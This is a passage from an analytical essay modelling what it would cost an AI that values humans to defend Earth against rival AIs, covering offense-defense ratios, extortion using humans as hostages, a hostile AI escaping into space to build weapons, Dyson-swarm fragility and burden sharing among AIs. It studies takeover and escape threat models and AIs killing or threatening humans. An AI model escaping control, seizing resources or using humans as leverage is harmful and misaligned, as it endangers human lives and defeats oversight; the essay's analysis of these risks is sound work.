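|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense far ahead, weak attackers | 1/10,000 | One millionth | One ten-billionth | A tenth |
| Even balance, modest attackers | 1 | One thousandth | One thousandth | A million times |
| Offense ahead, stronger attackers | 100 | One hundredth | Everything | A billion times |

In the last case, the defender could not match the attackers, because it would need all resources, including the one percent that the attackers own. At that ratio, a defender who owned everything else could match the attackers only if they held no more than just under one percent.

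The middle case, in which protecting humans takes a thousandth of all resources, rests on no extreme assumptions. Most countries spend a larger share of their output on their armed forces, and an AI that was fond of humans might willingly spend that much on protecting them. But an AI willing to set aside only a billionth would provide a millionth of what was needed. For protecting humans to take no more resources than sustaining them, k can be no higher than s ÷ a, which is one millionth if attackers spend a thousandth of all resources.

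It is hard to say which row applies even to a single weapon, because comparing energy gives a very different ratio from comparing equipment. Stopping relativistic projectiles with six laser shots each takes about 1/13,000 of the energy the attacker puts into them, which is close to the first row. But the lasers around Earth would weigh roughly 600,000 times as much as the solar collectors needed to launch the projectiles within a day, which is far beyond the last row. The weight ratio would still be in the hundreds if the launcher weighed a thousand times as much as the collectors.

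The answer also depends on what "all resources" means. The billionth is a share of everything an AI could ever reach, and most of that share is lost to delayed expansion. A war that used up the whole solar system would use almost none of a patient guardian's resources on that scale, apart from the time lost. If the war delayed the guardian's expansion by a century, the guardian would lose one part in 55 million of what it could reach, or 18 times the billionth. The middle row describes a worse case, in which hostile parties also expand and keep using a thousandth of everything.

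### What the model leaves out

Some of the resources needed for defense don't depend on the size of the attack. Even a rival with a single projectile could fire it from any direction, so Earth would need lasers at all 100 million sites. Two 10,000-tonne lasers at each site would total two trillion tonnes. A guardian that owned the solar system would need only a tiny share of its resources to build them, but a poorer one couldn't build them all.

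The ratio also changes with the size of the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* includes a standard model of missile defense, in which

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that isn't stopped hits its target. Out of 100 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides grow a hundredfold, 100 out of 10,000 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could prevent this by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Larger budgets on both sides might therefore make Earth harder to defend against projectiles, though not against germs that air filters can stop.

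Luck matters because a planet can't make up for one catastrophic loss with later successes. For a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, the risk of such a loss must stay below one in 100 million per year. If each extra shot cuts the risk tenfold, reducing it from one percent per year to that level takes six more shots per projectile. That is affordable, provided the shots don't all fail for the same reason.

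A guardian that owns nearly everything could still lose Earth if an attack is ready before the defense. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several will shape the future, models conflict using the time it takes to develop an attack, the time it takes to develop a defense, and how far the defender lags behind. If an attack takes two years to develop, a defense takes five, and the defender starts a year late, Earth is exposed for four years.

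Finally, k and a affect each other. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance and that defenses such as antimissile systems can be very destabilizing. A guardian with good defenses could attack others without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might build more weapons.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two equal states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. During peace, a greater offensive advantage makes both states spend more on deterring each other. Past some point they fight instead, and any further advantage makes the war shorter and less destructive. The states therefore do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where keeping the peace requires large armies and wars are long.

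In this model the loser disappears and the winner no longer needs an army. China's warring states fought for about 250 years before one of them conquered the rest in nine years. If one AI similarly defeated all the others, *a* would fall almost to zero and protecting humans would again take few resources, as long as the winner wanted them alive and the war had left Earth intact. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, because leaders have often started wars expecting a quick victory and ended up with years of slaughter.

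### What Earth is worth to an attacker

An AI that is indifferent to humans would attack Earth only for its resources. If Earth would add a billionth to everything the AI could ever own, the AI has no reason to use more than a billionth of that total to take it. The guardian then only has to make a successful attack require more than that, rather than match everything the rival owns. Defending Earth this well takes k billionths of all resources. Even if k is 100, that is one ten-millionth, or 10,000 times less than in the middle row of the table.

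Earth is worth much more to an AI that can't yet leave the solar system than to one that can. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, though Mercury and the asteroids would be easier to take apart. An attack is therefore most tempting early on, when the guardian has also had the least time to prepare.

An AI that wants humans dead for its own reasons would not spare them, however few resources that took. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says training might leave an AI with some strange goal concerning people. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on such a goal would probably replace it with something less specific. He guesses that after an AI takeover such motives would add about 8 percent to the chance of mass deaths and 4 percent to the chance of extinction.

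### Humans as hostages

A rival with no use for Earth may still threaten the people on it to extract something from those who care about them. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about whether animals suffer and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Greenblatt mentions the same danger for humans, and adds that an AI might carry out such a threat on behalf of another party that paid it. He expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

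Suppose a guardian would give up a share v of all resources to save humanity. An extortionist could hope to collect up to v, so it might spend up to v on a weapon. If offsetting each unit spent on the weapon takes k units of defense, the guardian would have to spend up to k × v. If k is below 1, this is less than humanity is worth to the guardian, so it has reason to defend humans. If k is above 1, it may do better to pay the ransom or let people die.

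The more an AI cares about humans, therefore, the more others can gain by threatening them. An AI that would give up only a billionth of resources for humans attracts hardly any extortion. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of an AI that would give up more than a thousandth. Threats against that AI could be worth a thousandth of all resources, the middle row of the table. Outsiders who pay AIs to keep humans alive would create the same incentive, because they could also be threatened with those humans' deaths.

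*Factors of extortion scenarios* examines when threats work. In its main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000. Bob would lose less by paying than by having his money destroyed, but others would then threaten him too. If Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to use it in retaliation, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500.

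A guardian could also make it known that it never gives in to threats. If everyone believed this, holding humans hostage would be pointless, and protecting them would take fewer resources. To keep its reputation, though, the guardian might one day have to let somebody carry out a threat, which could mean losing the only Earth there is. Better prediction may not help. The essay finds no obvious winner even when agents can read each other's source code. The extortionist might give up because it sees that its victim will refuse, or the victim might give in because it sees that the extortionist has bound itself to act.

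Several extortionists might also threaten Earth at once, each making a worse threat than the last. The guardian couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. According to the essay, this competition would probably work badly for the extortionists, because a victim facing endless demands has more reason to refuse them all.

### Defenders who stay on Earth

The model treats a as fixed, but attackers can acquire more resources. Barten therefore argues in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* that defenders must mobilize enough to beat any weapon someone could build from the resources they leave unused. Those resources include unowned asteroids, which an attacker could turn into weapons factories.

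Barten thinks friendly AIs could easily break this rule. They might work for companies, police forces or armies whose mandate doesn't extend to space, or for people who simply don't want to settle it. Barten argues that Earth would lose only if three more conditions held: several very capable AIs exist and none has taken decisive control, a hostile one escapes into space, and it can gather enough resources there to build a decisive weapon.

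Under favorable assumptions, this could happen quickly. Suppose the escaped AI starts with 1,000 tonnes of self-copying machinery that doubles every year, and turns it all into solar collectors weighing 10 grams per square meter. After about 20 years, it would gather as much sunlight as falls on the whole Earth. With enough material, it could capture the Sun's entire output 31 years after that. Defenders with only Earth's sunlight would then need a cost-exchange ratio below one in 2.2 billion.

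Defenders could satisfy the rule without using all the material themselves. They could keep the unused material harmless by patrolling the asteroid belt and stopping anyone from building weapons there. They would still have to leave Earth, and they might need legal permission to act against machines that had not yet broken any law. Otto.barten and Martin note that defenders would also have some advantages, including lawful access to money, workers and government cooperation.

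Barten also applies the rule to knowledge. If new science can yield a decisive weapon, defenders must discover enough of it to beat whatever others could still invent. That would be a serious burden during the next few decades. The burden disappears at technological maturity, but the rule about resources still applies.

### Large structures break easily

Two papers by the astronomer Brian Lacki support the commenter on Barten's essay who thought defenders on Earth could cheaply wreck a giant space laser. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates what happens to a Dyson swarm when its guidance fails and its parts drift onto crossing orbits. The average time before another part hits a given collector is roughly

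collision time ≈ time to orbit the star ÷ share of the sky that the swarm covers.

The exact figure depends on the swarm's shape. For a full swarm as far from the Sun as Earth is, Lacki gets about two months. But the swarm could be in ruins in a little over two days, because every collision produces fragments that cause more. At 30 kilometers per second, and with the material strength Lacki assumes, a fragment could shatter something 4,500 times its mass. Arranging the collectors in neat belts makes the collisions gentler, but once there is enough disorder for orbits to cross, it doesn't delay the first ones.

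Lacki studies how long abandoned swarms would last, but a working swarm can steer its collectors around wreckage, as satellites do now. An attacker would therefore have to disable the steering or add debris faster than the collectors could dodge it. Very thin collectors might also survive small holes. Even so, a few tonnes of gravel on the right orbit could do damage far out of proportion to their cost.

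Defenders on Earth might regret breaking up a swarm, because the dust could block their sunlight. Lacki (2026) explains in *Dust to Dust* that once collisions have ground the pieces down to about a thousandth of a millimeter, sunlight pushes them out of the system. If a full swarm at half of Earth's distance from the Sun weighed 10 grams per square meter, and sunlight blew all of it outward evenly as dust, Earth would catch about 320 million tonnes. Freitas calculated that 370 million tonnes of floating machines would block the Sun completely. Defenders would do much better to break a swarm while it was still small, but Barten replied that a hostile AI could build farther out.

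Fragility is a problem for the guardian too. If it expected to fight its equals, it might have to use scattered habitats, like those of Millidge's defender, instead of Dyson swarms. If these yielded 10 percent less, the guardian would lose a tenth of its resources, or 100 million times what it needs to sustain humans. But it would want this defense for its own safety even if there were no humans, so it seems wrong to count the loss as part of protecting them.

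### Who pays for the shield?

AIs that defend themselves may protect Earth without meaning to. If b is the share of the defense that they would have bought anyway, then

extra cost of protecting humans = (1 − b) × k × a.

In the middle row of the first table, b would have to reach 99.9999 percent to bring the extra cost down to the sustaining cost. That much overlap is unlikely, because AIs and humans are vulnerable to different things.

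| Threat | Why AIs might guard against it anyway | What humans would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted asteroids | Tracking rocks protects their factories | Engines to push a rock away from Earth |
| Relativistic projectiles | Watching for launchers protects anything that can't move | Lasers around Earth |
| Beams | Limits on where lasers point protect their collectors | A shield or shutters |
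| Engineered pathogens | They can't catch a disease | Masks, clean air or monitors in the body |
| Vacuum decay | It would destroy them too | Nothing more |

Humans would benefit most from the AIs' defenses while the AIs still depended on power stations and factories on Earth. Once the AIs had scattered their equipment through space, their best defense against projectiles and beams would be to move it, which would not protect a planet.

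Someone has to be willing to pay the remaining cost. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of lecture slides, describes this problem as a game between two countries. Each can defend the whole region or only its homeland. If at least one defends the region, both get a benefit B. Defending the region costs an extra C, which the countries split if both take part.

Now suppose the players are two AIs and the region is Earth. A shield takes 4 billionths of all resources to build, and human survival is worth 3 billionths to each AI. Human survival is worth more to the two AIs together than the shield takes, but neither would build it alone. Each also does better by leaving the other to build it, so without an agreement neither does, and humans go unprotected. If human survival is worth 5 billionths to each, either AI would build the shield alone rather than let humans die, but would prefer that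 the other build it. Suppose they choose independently and at random, split the resources needed if both choose to build, and set their odds so that neither could gain by changing its own. Then each chooses to build a third of the time, and neither does 44 percent of the time.

Real alliances show a milder form of this. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) predicted that allies would spend too little on their common defense and that the largest would pay more than their proportional share. Figures from NATO and the United Nations fitted the prediction. Allies with their own reasons to arm are an exception, and Zeckhauser later gave the example of Portugal, which spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defense while it still had colonies to hold. By the same logic, humans would be safest if the richest AI valued them, or if some AI had important property of its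 own on Earth.

Competition could prevent AIs from spending even the resources needed to keep humans alive. Greenblatt's optimism doesn't extend to AIs in a massive industrial race that they can't coordinate to slow down. If sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources, a slight fondness for humans won't be enough. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by delaying for a month. In a race, an AI that stops for a month ends up about 6 percent smaller than its rivals if industry doubles every year, and half their size if it doubles every month. Rivals twice its size might be able to destroy it.

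If all the AIs stopped for the same month, none would fall behind. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to make agreements much easier, with unbreakable contracts and negotiating costs close to zero. An agreement would solve both the race and the problem of the shield if the AIs reached it before the race began in earnest. Greenblatt points out that some AIs could start a fast expansion without the others, which would then have to make a deal with them or fight them.

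Having more AIs therefore helps humans in some ways and endangers them in others. *The polarity problem* suggests that several AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one, because humans would be less likely to lose all their power. But having several AIs also means more possible attackers, and more possible guardians who might wait for someone else to protect humans.

### Keeping what one starts with

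Most of these problems would shrink if defense had a large and permanent advantage, a possibility MacAskill considers in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. At technological maturity, no new invention could end that advantage, so even a weak party could keep its territory against a much stronger one. This would end conquest, which has been a major cause of changes in who rules whom.

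Whoever held a star system at the start could then keep it for as long as they liked. The first division would therefore strongly affect who held what in the long run, even if owners later sold or gave away some systems. MacAskill describes several ways this division might happen. Under "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favor the richest. Even a fair procedure could go wrong if the principle behind it was mistaken.

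Rulers might not need a permanent advantage from the start to keep power. MacAskill imagines rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then the next 40. An AI that controlled the solar system could do the same, building its defenses before any rival from another star could arrive.

If defense had the advantage between stars, humans who owned the solar system could keep Earth for billions of years, and aliens or AIs that had settled other stars could do little to take it. But that advantage would not protect humans who owned only Earth from a neighbor that owned the rest of the system.

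If a single AI controlled the whole system and wanted humans alive, it would have nobody nearby to guard them against and little to fear from further away. Protecting humans would then take almost no resources, and keeping them alive would take about a billionth of the resources available, as in the original argument. If the AI later stopped wanting humans alive, a distant civilization that cared about them could offer a trade for their survival, but the same defensive advantage would prevent it from taking Earth by force.
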